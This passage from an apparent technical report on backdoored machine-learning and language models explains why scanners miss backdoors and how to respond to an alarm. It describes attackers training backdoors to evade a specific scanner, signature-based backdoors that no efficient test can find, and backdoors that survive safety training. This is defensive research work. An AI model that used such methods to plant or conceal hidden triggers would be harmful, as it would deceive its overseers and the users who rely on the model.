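| Khilar's comparison of parameters | Parameters, the original model and a few clean fine-tuned ones | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |

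The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* and cover backdoors with a fixed output. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 13 does not rule out such a rate. When backdoors are rare, even a much lower rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a company scans 200 downloaded models, two of which have a backdoor, using a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The scanner will usually find both backdoors, but it will also flag about ten clean models.

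If the feedback method finds a backdoor in 2.2% of rounds and the rounds are independent, the tester needs about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding it. Over that many rounds, a clean model would cause at least one false alarm about 21% of the time. Both false alarms in the study came from Llama-3.2, so the rate for other models may be lower.

Attackers can also choose backdoors that don't leave the expected clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter as the trigger, which is a topic and a tone rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers had the backdoored model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether its poisoned data would appear in them. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. They tested only this sampling step, not Microsoft's complete scanner.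 However, the scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears in its samples.

Khilar defeated the method by adding a penalty for high values of the method's score to the attacker's training objective. The method then no longer picked out the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. A scanner that does well against ordinary backdoors may therefore miss one planted by an attacker who knows how the scanner works. The experiments used a made-up question-answering task, and the two models in the main result have well under a billion parameters.

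### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no scanner can catch every backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One of their results applies to any classifier, as long as the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model:

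- If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer.
- Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.

The attacker has the private key and can give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Unforgeability, which makes signatures useful for protecting a model, here protects the backdoor. This result does not cover a tester who can read the parameters, since that person might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

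Their other result covers testers who have the parameters and even the training data, but only for certain simple models with one layer of randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. Distinguishing the manipulated numbers from properly generated ones would require solving a problem thought to be infeasible. Tests that look for statistical patterns in a model's internal responses fail because an efficient test that worked would also solve that problem.

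Later work extends the second result to more realistic models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that works in some networks with many layers and would be hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike the backdoor in the second result, theirs makes the network produce nearly the same output for two very different inputs. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret can manipulate the model's answers at least as effectively as the attacker can.

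*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Its proof concerns distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one with random noise added to its parameters. The proof does not apply to an owner who has a tag for the original model, because the tag will not verify if the parameters have changed. The danger is greatest when the model comes from an untrusted supplier and no authenticated clean version exists.

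Attackers who can only poison data have a harder time hiding a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training program learns the rule that separates inputs with a trigger from those without. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the training program can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

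Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule depended on one of 16 numbers in the input, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a complicated way, both sets of models did no better than guessing. The defender still has to get examples of a trigger that nobody has seen yet, which is usually the hard part. The result also doesn't cover clean-label attacks that optimise the inputs, or an attacker who controls the parameters or the random numbers.

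An owner who outsources training should therefore supply the random seeds, or have several parties generate them together, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. The owner would also need evidence that the supplier used those seeds, such as one of the computationally intensive proofs of training.

### What to do after an alarm

The company should first take the model out of service, or at least remove its access to anything important, and keep copies of the model, its training data and the manifests. It can then run the same test on a model it knows is clean. If that model also fails, the cause may be the test or a natural weakness.

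If the alarm looks real, the company can use the tagged provenance to trace the trigger or the suspicious records to a source, as with the dishonest annotator. It should set aside everything from that source, even the records that look harmless, because the tests may have missed some of the poison.

The company then removes those records, computes a tag over the new manifest and retrains from a point before the poison entered. It may not have to start again if it saved and tagged copies of the parameters during training. For example, if its records show that the suspicious batch was first used 60% of the way through the run, it can continue from the last copy saved before that point. If the pretrained model is suspect, all the copies may contain the backdoor, and the company needs a different starting model. It should test the retrained model in the same way as the old one, because any poison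 left in the data can plant the backdoor again.

Training the existing model a little longer on clean data may be enough when the company knows the unwanted behaviour, can train directly against it and can measure whether it has gone. If the company doesn't know the behaviour, further training may not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors faded at very different rates under clean training. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced their attack's success only in some cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training of the usual kind.

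Repairing only the suspicious parameters is no safer. Khilar reset all the parameters the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. According to the final report on IARPA's programme, completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem.

An owner who can't retrain a model, because it costs too much or because they never had the data, can add random noise to every input before it reaches the model. This can disrupt triggers made of very small changes, even if the owner hasn't found the backdoor. But the owner has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger. Replacing the model is safer if the owner can neither retrain it nor rule out a backdoor, and the model both processes messages from strangers and can make payments or run programs.
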